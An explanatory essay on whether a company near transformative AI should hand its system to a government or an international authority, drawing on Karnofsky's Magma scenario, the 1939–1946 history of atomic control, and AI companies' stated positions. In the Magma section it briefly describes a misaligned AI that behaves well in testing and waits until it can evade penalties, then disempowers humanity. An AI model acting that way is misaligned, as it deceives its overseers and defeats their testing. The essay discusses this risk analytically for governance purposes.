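# Handing a transformative AI system to a government or an international body

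## The decision facing a developer close to transformative AI

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that could automate most scientific and technical work and so change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defined the term in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) as any future AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition covers any system with those effects, however it works. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a related term defined by ability, and means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. A system that could do the research of a thousand laboratories but was bad at arguing court cases would be transformative without being AGI.

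A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. One of them may conclude that its next system will be transformative. It could keep control of that system or transfer control, in whole or in part, to its national government, a coalition of states or an international authority. Its leaders would have to choose without knowing how safe the system is or how close their competitors are.

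Training a model is expensive, but the result is a file containing the model's weights, a very large set of numbers. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model, so a thief who copies the file has in effect stolen the system. The system may also be misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Control over it consists of decision rights, which are the powers to train a model, release it, restrict it, put it to a given use or shut it down. The company's owners need not hold these rights, which can be divided among different bodies.

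### The deployment problem

Karnofsky and his colleague Luke Muehlhauser used "AI deployment problem" to mean the question of how and when to build and use powerful AI when its safety and rivals' progress are both uncertain. An appendix to Karnofsky's *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century* (2022) gives the example of an AI company whose head is at least 95% confident that three more months of affordable scaling would produce a "virtual scientist", able to automate research and quickly develop extremely advanced technologies. Making it safe with any confidence would take at least another year, and the head of the company has little idea whether other companies are at the same point. Should the company build the system anyway, propose a joint slowdown to its competitors, or ask its government for help? If it goes to the government, Karnofsky wrote, "what exactly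 should you be asking of whom?" He knew of no plausible general answer to what the company should do, and of at most a handful of people who were trying to produce one within a year.

He worked on the problem himself over the following months, using a fictional company called Magma. *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022) opens with Magma's leaders believing they can develop transformative AI within a year. They expect to have between six months and two years before anyone else is likely to deploy a comparable system. The rest of the world is much as it was in 2022.

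Magma faces two dangers. Action risk is the chance that Magma itself deploys a misaligned system, which then disempowers humanity. Good behaviour in testing would not show that the system is aligned, because penalising bad behaviour may only teach it to wait until it can get away with it. Inaction risk is the chance that Magma holds back and somebody less careful deploys a misaligned system instead. Delay lowers action risk but raises inaction risk. Karnofsky compared the situation to a race through a minefield in which a single mine could kill all the racers.

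Karnofsky then added a second fictional body, the International AI Agency (IAIA), whose name is modelled on that of the International Atomic Energy Agency. It could be anything from a private nonprofit to a treaty-backed agency. Its job is to track projects that might produce transformative AI and to censure or shut down the dangerous ones. He divided the story of Magma and IAIA into three phases.

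Phase 1 lasts until someone has a system that is both transformative and reliably aligned. During this time, Magma researches alignment and guards its weights. It also seeks deals with competitors, including mergers, that would ease the pressure to race, and shares usable evidence about the danger with other companies. IAIA monitors projects and presses companies to test and secure their systems properly.

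Phase 2 begins once Magma has an aligned system while less cautious developers might still deploy dangerous ones. Magma deploys its safe systems widely, through sales, nonprofit work and partnerships with governments. The systems find and patch security holes, look for signs that misaligned AI is operating, and speed up research on aligning their successors. Magma also has to keep improving them, since the defence works only while the more cautious developers have the stronger systems.

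Phase 3 starts when misaligned AI is no longer a serious danger anywhere. Karnofsky expected that even then, some people and governments might use advanced technology to seize power and keep it permanently.

Magma keeps its system throughout. States are partners and customers, and IAIA relies mainly on informal influence, with governments following its recommendations because they find them well argued. Karnofsky considered state force only for the case where these means look likely to fail and somebody is about to deploy a system whose harm even the best safe systems could not contain. IAIA, with Magma's support, would then urge governments to suppress dangerous projects by any means necessary, including cyberattack and a credible threat of military intervention. He warned that whoever approaches a government with this request should already know it well, because officials might instead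 conclude that they should deploy the most advanced AI before their rivals do.

The plan assumes, as Karnofsky stated openly, that Magma and IAIA both mean well and that each believes this of the other. The assumption is a sensible way to find out what good strategies look like, but it also removes most of the reasons to take the system away from Magma. A real company would be judging itself, and Karnofsky noted that a developer could easily persuade itself that its systems are safer than everyone else's and that it should therefore go ahead. He left open what to ask of a government and which government to ask.

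Later plans have not closed this gap. *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, from early 2025, returns to Magma and gives it three possible end points. Magma may automate its research so thoroughly that its human researchers become obsolete. It may join other developers in a long pause, which is the preferred outcome. Or it may slow down alone and let others overtake it, partly to show, by giving up its lead, that its warnings are sincere. The paper allows that Magma might be part of a joint project by then, but it does not list a handover to a government as an end point.

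Plans that do end with handing the system to a government tend not to justify that ending. One reader of *The Checklist*, a safety plan for an AI company, commented that the plan seemed to be to solve alignment and then "hand things off to the government", with no argument that this would be an acceptable outcome. The reader was concerned because officials facing the decision would probably ask the people who write such plans what to do, and might then adopt whatever those people had written.

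### What a company can transfer, and to whom

Public debate often calls all these possibilities nationalisation, which strictly means that a state takes ownership or full control of a company or its key assets. The Cairo Review's 2026 analysis *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats formal seizure as the extreme end of a continuum and examines who has custody of a model, who controls access to it, who may release it and who has final authority. A developer can transfer some of these forms of control and keep the rest.

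The smallest transfer a developer can make is to share information, which may be notice of a large training run, the results of safety tests, or access to a new model before its public release. The recipient can evaluate the model and prepare for its effects but has no power to stop it. Early access is still valuable, because a government can use an unreleased model that is good at finding software flaws to repair its own networks or break into those of others.

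A veto over release goes further, since the company must then get the recipient's consent before it sells the model or publishes the weights. But if the veto applies only to public release, the company could still do a great deal with transformative AI internally without that consent, above all use it to develop the next generation of AI.

Shares and board seats give a public body a say in the company's decisions, and how much of a say depends on the votes attached. A government with a tenth of the ordinary shares may get little besides dividends. A "golden share", a special share whose holder can block major decisions, can carry more control than a far larger ordinary stake.

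A developer that gives a government its model's weights cannot reverse the transfer, because weights are easy to copy and the developer has no good way to confirm that the recipient has deleted every copy. If the developer keeps a copy, both it and the government can run the system. If it gives up its only copy, it loses the system. By contrast, a legislature can repeal a veto, and a treasury can sell its shares.

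In the most complete handover, the company transfers the whole project, including weights, computers, research plans and staff. This creates a national project if one government takes direct control, or an international project if several governments own and govern it together. Staff are the hardest part to transfer because researchers can resign. The Cairo Review makes this point about China, where the state has far more leverage over private firms than the US government does. A nationalised Chinese lab that lost its best researchers could fall behind even with privileged access to the state's computers.

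The choice of recipient matters as much as the size of the transfer. "The government" might mean a civilian agency, a defence ministry or a small group around the head of government, which differ in expertise, secrecy and who can hold them to account. A coalition of states could act through an agreement without owning anything. In *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario that the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) from 2030 to 2040. A commentary on the plan, *Total research transparency would be nice*, describes it as essentially an arms control deal, in which the two countries jointly regulate the most advanced AI so that neither has to fear that the other will cut corners. Such a deal moves decisions about the pace of AI development from companies to governments.

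An international authority could be anything from a forum to an operator with its own data centres. In the summer of 2026, leading scientists called for a body that would coordinate efforts to contain AI risks, according to the Federation of American Scientists in *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. That role is much more limited than holding a developer's model weights. A developer might also stand aside for another company, a possibility OpenAI's charter provides for.

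A company that voluntarily transfers its system can choose the recipient and the timing, and can attach conditions, such as a ban on certain uses. If it is forced to hand the system over, it may lose all of these choices. Compulsion is likely to come gradually. The Cairo Review predicts that the US government will first require reporting and model evaluations, then grant only conditional permission for some training runs and releases, and then draw the companies into classified and military work. Outright nationalisation would become a serious option only if these measures failed to satisfy the government, or after a crisis.

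The same analysis names four developments that could speed this up:

- a model that crosses a widely recognised threshold of danger
- a leap in capability that officials hear about too late
- military dependence on the companies' models
- a shock from abroad, such as a Chinese breakthrough

These are one analyst's forecasts, but they matter for the company's timing. A developer that expects to be forced to hand over its system has a reason to offer terms early, while it can still bargain.

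### Four questions for any recipient

Whoever ends up with control, four questions bear on how it would turn out.

1. Capacity: could the recipient run the system safely? It would need people who understand the system, security that can withstand foreign intelligence services, and the ability to decide quickly. It would also need to keep all this up through elections, budget fights and changes of leadership.
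2. Legitimacy: who has the better claim to decide for the people affected? A claim can rest on consent, on law or on accountability to those who bear the consequences. An elected government has such a claim over its own citizens and a much weaker one over everybody else.
3. Militarisation: would the recipient turn the system to military use? A system that automates research can automate weapons research too. Armed forces would want it whatever its makers had intended.
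4. Escalation: how would rival states react? They might speed up their own programmes, steal the weights or attack the data centres. They might also become readier to negotiate.

A company that keeps its system has to answer these questions too, and its record on them is mixed. Developers have a large advantage in capacity because they employ the people who built the models, but they are weak on security. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, that keeping weights from determined states may be impossible without government assistance. *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* lists lobbying for such assistance among Magma's most urgent early tasks. This is a strong argument for involving the state, but it does little to justify state control, since a government can help protect the weights without deciding how the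 company develops or uses its models. Commercial pressure is another problem. Karnofsky thought that making a system safe enough to sell could take much less work than making it robustly safe, so a company guided by its market may stop too early.

A private company has little legitimacy to make decisions for the world, because nobody outside it chose its directors to do so. A public office would not necessarily have more. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Principles for the AGI Race* that developers should seek as broad and legitimate an authority for their decisions as circumstances permit. As a cautionary example, he cites the Manhattan Project, the wartime US programme that built the atomic bomb, which the officials in charge concealed from most of Congress. A company that hands its system to a secret government programme gives it to a few officials, and the legislature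 may know no more about it than before.

A privately controlled system can still be put to military use. Karnofsky's list of uses for Magma's AI included helping "some appropriate government" or multilateral body enforce rules on AI development, including through military applications, though he added that this raised many concerns of its own. *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* has Magma strengthen the armed forces of democracies as one way to defend against dangerous AI. Magma remains a private company in both plans. Private control can preserve a developer's power to refuse military work, but only for as long as the state tolerates refusal.

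Rival governments decide whether to escalate based on what they believe about a company, regardless of who owns it. According to The Cairo Review, Chinese analysts already take the ties between American AI companies and US security agencies as proof that Washington will put its security claims above a company's own values, while many American analysts regard Chinese companies as effectively nationalised. If so, staying private does less to prevent escalation than a developer might hope, because Beijing may already be reacting to the company as if it were a government project. An open transfer could still increase the risk by removing any remaining doubt about government control.

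### When a transfer lowers the total risk

A transfer lowers the total risk only if it removes more danger than it adds. It might reduce racing between developers and the risk of theft, and remove the unaccountable power of a private company, but it might also lead to abuse by the state, military use, hostile reactions from rivals and mismanagement.

None of these gains is guaranteed. One company's transfer doesn't stop its competitors, so domestic racing slows only if the recipient can restrain them too, and a race between states may speed up in the meantime. Whether one project would be safer than several is also disputed. Theft becomes less likely if the recipient guards the weights better than the company did, but a second copy elsewhere gives thieves another target. Private power becomes accountable only if courts, legislators or voters can check whoever receives it. Otherwise the transfer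 contributes to a concentration of power, in which a small group gains control that others can no longer check or reverse. A state is better placed than a company to gain such control because it already has police and an army.

A developer should compare handing over its system with what would happen otherwise, which may be quite different from the present. If a careless competitor is three months behind, a developer that keeps control will have to live with the competitor's system as well as its own. If the government would seize the weights within the year, the developer is choosing between a transfer on its own terms and one on the government's.

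Some errors are also easier to correct than others. A company that regrets granting early access can withhold its next model, unless the law has since made access a duty, but it cannot take back weights it has handed over. That favours starting with transfers the company can revoke, provided there is time to go further later. Magma had between six months and two years, which is not long to staff an agency, secure its buildings and win the trust of rival governments. In 2022 Karnofsky advised starting the groundwork at once, by training people and working out how to monitor AI projects, although he thought it too early to push for a regulator.

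## The atomic bomb: handed to one government, then offered to the world

The history of the atomic bomb between 1939 and 1946 includes attempts at both handovers an AI developer might consider. First a group of physicists and then Britain gave their work to the US government, which built and used the bomb. The US government then offered to put the whole field under an international authority, on terms the Soviet Union would not accept. Modern calls for a "Manhattan Project" for AI take their name from the first transfer, but the failed second one is just as relevant to a company deciding whom to trust with its system.

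### From a physicist's letter to an army project

The physicists at first asked the government for little. In the *Einstein-Szilard Letter* (August 1939), Albert Einstein told President Franklin Roosevelt that a nuclear chain reaction in uranium would almost certainly be possible soon. A bomb was "conceivable", though it might be too heavy to carry by air and have to go by ship. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. Einstein suggested that Roosevelt appoint somebody he trusted, perhaps unofficially, to keep government departments informed, secure uranium ore and find money for the university laboratories, some of which could come from private donors. He set no conditions on the use of a bomb.

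Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist working in the United States, had drafted the letter. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), an adviser to the president delivered it on 11 October, and Roosevelt responded by setting up a Uranium Committee and providing $6,000 for research. The full industrial effort began only two years later, the day before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor.

British research helped bring about the atomic bomb. The British government set up the MAUD Committee in 1940, and its members began their 1941 *MAUD report* by admitting that they had started with "more skepticism than belief". They now thought an effective uranium bomb was possible, and they urged cooperation with American scientists. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed wartime science for the US government, received a draft in July, days after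 a report from the US National Academy of Sciences had disappointed Bush. In November the academy's uranium committee told the academy's president that explosive fission might become the main factor in military action within a few years (National Academy of Sciences, 1941).

Neither the physicists nor Britain had the means to build the bomb in wartime. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the period for people working on AI governance, puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at about $1.9 billion in wartime dollars. Britain had started the first concerted bomb programme, but it had more pressing uses for its resources, so it paused the programme and sent its experts to the American project as a junior partner. If the physicists or Britain had kept control, they would probably not have had a bomb before the war ended.

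### What Britain's conditions were worth

Britain, unlike Einstein, set conditions in the *Quebec Agreement*, which Roosevelt and Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, approved on 19 August 1943. Their governments promised never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or share information with third parties without each other's consent. A Combined Policy Committee in Washington, with three American members, two British and one Canadian, would agree the programme of work, allocate scarce materials and settle disputes about what the agreement meant.

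On paper, the consent clause gave Britain a veto over the use of the bomb. The other terms were less generous. Scientists in the two countries who were working on the same problem could exchange information freely, but sharing information about the design and operation of large plants required a separate arrangement in each case. After the war, Britain would receive whatever industrial and commercial benefits the US president considered fair. The stated reason was that the United States was bearing far more of the expense.

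Britain consented to the bombing of Japan in July 1945, so nobody found out what would have happened if it had refused. The partnership ended soon afterwards. Roosevelt and Churchill had kept their agreement to cooperate on atomic development secret from most policymakers, including Harry Truman, who became president when Roosevelt died in April 1945. Zaidi and Dafoe recount that Truman ignored the agreement when he found out about it. In August 1946 he signed the Atomic Energy Act, which created a civilian commission to run the American programme and barred it from sharing atomic secrets with other countries, including Britain. Britain gave up its right of consent in 1948. By then it had restarted its own programme, for which it had to build the kind of plants that Roosevelt and Churchill had thought it wasteful to duplicate. It tested a bomb in October 1952.

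Conditions set when a technology is handed over may not bind later governments, and Britain's case suggests three reasons. A president made the promise, and Congress, which had never approved it, could pass laws that ignored it. Secrecy made that easier, because legislators did not know about the promise. Britain had also lost most of its bargaining power, since its scientists had already told the Americans what they knew and the large plants were in the United States.

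An AI company would be exposed in all three ways if it gave a government its model weights in return for a private promise about how they would be used. A published contract or a statute would be harder to ignore, although a later legislature could still change the statute. The company might best protect itself by keeping something the government still needed, such as the staff who could train the next model, but this would work only while the government preferred cooperating with the company to forcing it to comply.

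### What the scientists could still decide

The scientists in the Manhattan Project had no veto. In June 1945, a month after Germany surrendered, Franck, Hughes and colleagues at the project's Chicago laboratory wrote in *The Franck Report* (1945) that fear of a German bomb had been the compelling reason for building one so quickly. That reason had gone, and the likely target was now Japan. They advised against a surprise attack and proposed that the United States demonstrate the bomb first, in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of the United Nations.

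Franck and his colleagues made a mostly strategic argument. If international control of the bomb was achievable, a surprise attack might destroy the chance of it, because other countries would not trust a government that had secretly built such a weapon and suddenly used it. If control was unachievable, the United States would still gain by waiting, because an arms race would start no later than the morning after the first demonstration, and American production was about to enter a stage that would yield a substantial stockpile in five or six years. But they recognized that waiting might also end public funding for the work, and that leaks could start the race anyway.

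The scientists were too late. On 1 June the Interim Committee, which advised Truman on the bomb, had concluded that the United States should use it against Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017). Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. The committee reaffirmed its decision on 21 June, according to Wikipedia's *Franck Report*. The scientists normally reached policymakers through a panel of four senior colleagues, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, the head of the Los Alamos laboratory. Project officials inked out some sentences in every copy of the report.

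Szilard then tried to reach the president directly. In his first draft, reproduced by Atomic Archive as *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, he asked Truman to rule out using atomic bombs in the current phase of the war. Fifty-nine people signed it, and he softened it to win more signatures. In the final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), Szilard and 69 co-signers asked Truman not to use the bombs unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Even in that case, they asked him to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. They acknowledged that the Army held the bombs and that the decision to use them was the president's.

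According to the Nuclear Museum's page on the *Szilard Petition*, neither Truman nor the secretary of war saw the petition before the bombing of Hiroshima. Gene Dannen, who transcribed it, describes lists in the Manhattan Project's files that sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and give the dates some of them left the project. Dannen thinks officials probably drew up the lists to retaliate against the signers.

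An elected president had a better claim to decide how to fight a war than seventy employees of a laboratory, and Franck and his colleagues themselves claimed no authority on national policy. But the officials' claim was weakened by the fact that the public and most of its representatives did not know there was a decision to make. The scientists recovered some influence once the bomb was public, and about thirty of them went to Washington in late 1945 to lobby over the new atomic laws.

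Secrecy also made the government worse at judging how long its lead would last. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, usually said from late 1945 that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. The Franck group had expected rival countries to overcome the American head start in three or four years, and the first Soviet test came in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Zaidi and Dafoe explain that Groves could win such arguments by citing information his opponents were not allowed to have. Bush, Conant and Szilard all thought a Soviet bomb could come much sooner, but the project's secrecy rules stifled them.

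The same rules confused the armed forces. In January 1946 military planners drew up an attack on 17 Soviet cities that needed 196 atomic bombs, counting reserves, but at the end of that year the United States had only about seven. The government had been much better at building the weapon than at thinking clearly about what to do with it.

### An authority that would own the dangerous work

In December 1945 Joseph Stalin, the Soviet leader, agreed to a United Nations commission to study the control of atomic energy. The United States needed a proposal to bring to the commission, so a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants to draft one. They finished in less than eight weeks. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public development agency. The others were Oppenheimer and three business executives.

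Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues set out their plan in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report. The consultants started with the obvious scheme, in which countries promise not to build bombs and international inspectors check that they keep the promise, but unanimously rejected it. Producing atomic power involves many of the same steps as producing material for bombs, so inspectors would have to check every stage from the mine onwards. A single plant for separating uranium might need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. They would need to know as much as the plant's operators, but the work would be too dreary to attract people that good. Every visit would also call the host country's honesty into question.

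The consultants proposed to take the dangerous work away from countries altogether. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium and run the mines and refineries. It would also own and operate the plants that produced bomb material, including the American ones at Hanford and Oak Ridge. Only the Authority would do research on atomic explosives, so that it would be the first to learn of new dangers. Countries and companies could still do other research, make radioactive isotopes and eventually run power stations, under licence from the Authority. Countries would have given up far more than they did by pooling resources in CERN, the European physics laboratory, or Intelsat, the satellite consortium, because they considered this work vital to their defence.

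Exclusive ownership would make cheating easier to detect. Inspectors would not have to find out what happens to the output of uranium mines that countries run for peaceful purposes, because any mine not run by the Authority would be a warning. This works because uranium is scarce and is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, so anyone who wants a bomb has to start with it.

The consultants also planned for the scheme's collapse. The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among countries so that none could gain a decisive advantage by seizing those on its territory. The consultants were right to worry about seizure, because an international authority has no territory of its own and a host government with an army can take over anything within its borders.

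The plan's technical weakness was its reliance on "denaturing", which meant mixing reactor fuel with another form of the same element so that it could still produce power but would not explode. The consultants conceded that a skilled country could reverse the process with a large effort. Groves and some scientists soon criticised them for relying on it, and denaturing never became the safeguard they had hoped for.

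The plan also left open when the United States would disarm. The consultants did not settle what would happen to the existing bombs, and Acheson's committee pointed out in its covering letter that the United States would not have to stop making more when the Authority opened. The United States would release its knowledge in stages, and the committee estimated that the first stage might save up to a year for a country that could otherwise build a bomb in five years.

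### Baruch's terms and the Soviet reply

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal to the UN commission, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and altered their plan. On 14 June 1946 he told the commission that its members had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005).

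The original plan depended on cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, it relied more on openness than on quick punishment. Baruch wanted swift and certain punishment for any country that broke the agreement, possibly including atomic attack. He also wanted to stop the permanent members of the UN Security Council, including the Soviet Union, from vetoing action on atomic matters.

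Baruch also changed the order of steps, putting a survey of Soviet resources before the United States revealed or surrendered anything comparable. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium supplies, and that Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have withdrawn after the survey having given up very little.

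Baruch also made a less famous change that damaged the logic of the plan. He returned uranium mining and refining to private industry, under inspection or licence from the Authority. Mines that the Authority did not own would then be lawful, so inspectors would again have to work out where the ore was going. The consultants had proposed international ownership to avoid this problem.

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with disarmament first. A treaty would ban atomic weapons and require countries to destroy all existing ones within three months of its taking effect. Only the United States had any at the time. Each country would punish violations under its own laws. The Security Council veto would remain, and two committees under the Council would oversee compliance and the exchange of scientific information. The American government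 could not accept early disarmament on these terms, and historians believe the Soviet government did not expect it to.

The commission voted on Baruch's plan in December 1946. Ten members supported it, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Everyone understood the abstentions as a veto, since a plan to control atomic weapons was worth little without the Soviet Union. The Soviet test of 1949 ended the American monopoly that the plan would have handed over, and the commission closed in 1952. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) describes the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, as a much weaker successor that took partial measures against the spread of the bomb.

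### Why the offer failed

One explanation for the failure is that Baruch negotiated badly. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all thought his campaign against the veto was pointless, because if a major power broke the treaty, the others could act against it, and even go to war, whatever the Security Council's rules allowed. But Baruch had told the American public that removing the veto was essential, which left him little room to compromise. On this view, a more patient negotiator with the original plan might have done better.

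Stalin's attitude makes that doubtful. After August 1945 he was determined to have his own bomb, and he opposed foreign inspection on Soviet territory. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building the bomb, and that Stalin well understood that Truman would not give up his bombs either.

Gromyko was probably right about Truman's government, which had lost interest in a deal by the middle of 1946 and was negotiating mainly for propaganda. Many officials had only ever supported international control if the United States gave up nothing important. They expected the American monopoly to last for years and counted on the bomb to offset larger Soviet armies in Europe. If Stalin read them correctly, Soviet refusal was partly a response to American reluctance, and neither government was solely to blame, because each one's refusal justified the other's.

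Zaidi and Dafoe argue that inspections would have been an obstacle even for sincere negotiators. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would have shown it which Soviet plants to bomb and where they were, while any the Soviet Union could accept might have missed a secret Soviet programme. They conclude that the negotiations failed for several reasons, each sufficient on its own, and that better policymaking would probably not have prevented the failure. Success would have needed very different conditions, such as roughly equal military power or less conflict over Europe and Asia. They acknowledge that this was a single episode and that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones.

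The proposed authority also had a legitimacy problem. The United States and its allies dominated the United Nations, and Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any international controlling body to be American in practice. A vote of ten to none did not change that suspicion. Public consent to the American offer was uncertain at home too. In September 1945 about 70 per cent of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, although 90 per cent doubted that the United States could keep it for long.

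Recent writers have drawn lessons for AI from this failure, but the record only partly supports them. Signore Galilei concludes that the best people can negotiate in good faith and still achieve nothing. That may be true in general, but by mid-1946 neither government was negotiating in good faith. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, attributes the failure to countries' reluctance to surrender sovereignty and suggests that in arms control the surrender is largely symbolic. But the American plan called for a real surrender of mines, factories and eventually bombs, and the Soviet Union would also have given away military intelligence.

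While diplomats argued, both countries continued their atomic programmes. The bombing of Japan had already led Stalin to speed his up. The American monopoly also created a temptation to attack before it ended. Several American generals favoured a preventive war against the Soviet Union, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually associated with pacifism, called for the United States to threaten one. The war never happened, partly because the public was tired of war, the United States had too few bombs, and it had poor intelligence about where the Soviet plants were. A national AI project that pulled clearly ahead of its rivals could create the same temptation, and the rivals would have reason to fear an attack.

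### How much of this applies to AI

The first difference Zaidi and Dafoe list between AI and the bomb is that AI is a commercial product, whereas the bomb was a state weapon from the time it received major funding. Companies build most AI and would probably continue whatever governments did. AI already has uses throughout the economy, while the economic value of atomic energy in 1946 was mostly a guess. AI's dangers are also harder to see, and a country's work on it is harder for outsiders to check. A country that can survive a nuclear attack and retaliate gains little from additional bombs, but there is no obvious point at which a further lead in AI stops being useful.

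The fact that an AI model can be copied matters most for an international authority. A company that surrenders its weights may keep a copy, and a thief may already have another, whereas a country that surrenders its uranium no longer has it. An authority for AI therefore could not secure its position by owning the model, as the Atomic Development Authority would have done by owning the mines. It would have to control something that cannot be copied, such as the specialised computers that train and run the most capable systems.

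An authority over AI would also struggle to separate dangerous work from safe work. The consultants of 1946 could assign physical plants to one side or the other, and even they had to rely on denaturing. A model that can automate research is the same file whether its user is designing medicines or weapons. Any plan to give an authority the dangerous uses and leave companies the rest would need a technical method of keeping the two apart, and the experience with denaturing is a good reason to test that method before signing a treaty that depends on it.

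Commercial ownership gives an AI company choices that the physicists lacked. It has the staff, computers and revenue to keep developing its system, so it has the capacity to keep control rather than transfer it. It can also ask for more in return for a transfer than Szilard could in 1939. These advantages don't strengthen its claim to decide for everyone else. Its bargaining power also depends on timing, as Britain's did, because a government that already has the weights and has hired the researchers has less reason to honour its promises.

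An AI system would come into military use differently from the bomb. The physicists approached Roosevelt because they feared a German weapon, so they could hardly be surprised that the Army took over. An AI company would be transferring a system with mostly civilian uses, and officials would decide on military ones later. The Chicago scientists agreed to build a weapon against Germany and then watched their government prepare to use it on Japan. A company should likewise expect the purpose of its system to change after it has lost the power to object.

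The basic science of AI is far more public than the work of the Manhattan Project was, so secrecy would be a choice. Outsiders can study released models and challenge official estimates. A closed national project would give up much of that scrutiny, and its director could gain the kind of influence Groves had, as the only person who could claim to know how far behind the rivals were.

Any agreement between countries at different stages of AI development would face almost the same disputes over inspection and the order of steps. The leading country will not want to give up its advantage before it can see what the others are doing, and the others will not want to reveal their programmes while the leader still has that advantage. Software may be harder to inspect than uranium plants, and inspectors who examine a rival's data centres closely enough to detect cheating might also learn enough to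 copy its methods or sabotage its machines.

Signore Galilei suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. History offers some support, since the International Atomic Energy Agency was created, while the proposed Atomic Development Authority never was. But the agency was founded only in 1957, when both superpowers had hydrogen bombs. Partial measures came too late to prevent the arms race, though they later helped manage the spread of nuclear weapons.

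The period offers more encouraging evidence of how quickly governments can change their minds. Within ten months of Hiroshima, the only country with atomic bombs had officially proposed to give them up, an idea that would have looked absurd a few years earlier. But support for cooperation did not last. Reports of Soviet spies in February 1946 turned many Americans against it, and by mid-1947 Oppenheimer himself was asking the US delegate to withdraw from the talks.

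A horrifying demonstration of the bomb had made the proposal politically possible, but there may be no comparable demonstration with AI before it is too late to act. Very few people knew about the bomb before August 1945, so hardly anyone had worked out how control of it might work. AI companies and governments do not have that excuse. They could settle much of what a transfer would require, including who would inspect whom and in what order, before a crisis forces them to improvise.

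## What OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have said about giving up control

People at the leading AI companies have discussed giving up control of their systems since at least 2017. OpenAI has made the most explicit promise, to stop competing with a careful rival that gets close to AGI first. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has long hoped that scientists from around the world would take the last steps together. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, would leave development with companies but let governments block dangerous models. These positions differ widely in how much a company would give up, and none includes terms for handing over a finished system.

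### The "countries plan"

In 2017 OpenAI was a young nonprofit whose founders wanted enough money to compete with Google. One founder, Elon Musk, later testified about the falling-out that followed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. Another, Greg Brockman, reportedly thought governments might provide the money.

Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction* summarizes an investigation by *The New Yorker*. Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on ethics and policy, had suggested an international body to cooperate on AI safety and prevent an arms race. Brockman instead talked about setting world powers, including China and Russia, against each other, perhaps by starting a bidding war for OpenAI's technology. People inside the company called this the "countries plan". Hedley said nobody disputed that the technology might be the most destructive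 ever invented, and summed up the proposal as "what if we sold it to Putin?" OpenAI calls this account "ridiculous", but PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders* reports that other former employees contradict the denial.

*Puppet Masters*, by Al-Sibai, reports that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner had earlier told a podcast that he had heard of a similar plan "from multiple people". In his version, the bidders were the United States, China and Russia. His account is secondhand, and his sources may be the same people who later spoke to *The New Yorker*, so it adds less than a separate witness would. Senior people at OpenAI very probably discussed the idea, but it is much less clear how seriously they took it.

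An auction would be a bad way to choose a recipient, because the highest bidder might not be competent or accountable, and every government that heard about the sale would have reason to fear being outbid. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party follows its own interest and all end up worse off.

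### The promise to assist a competitor

OpenAI made almost the opposite commitment in its 2018 charter. It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. It would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

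This promise applies only if OpenAI is behind in the race. Magma, the leading company in Karnofsky's scenario, would have no obligation under such a clause. The leading company has the most to hand over, but the charter contains no matching promise for when OpenAI is ahead.

The charter doesn't specify who would make this judgment either. Somebody would have to estimate the rival's chance of success, which depends on research the rival keeps secret, and decide whether the rival has good values and takes safety seriously. Unless OpenAI agreed to let an outsider do this, its own leaders would decide whether to stop running their business. They could always conclude, perhaps sincerely, that the rival was close to succeeding but not careful enough.

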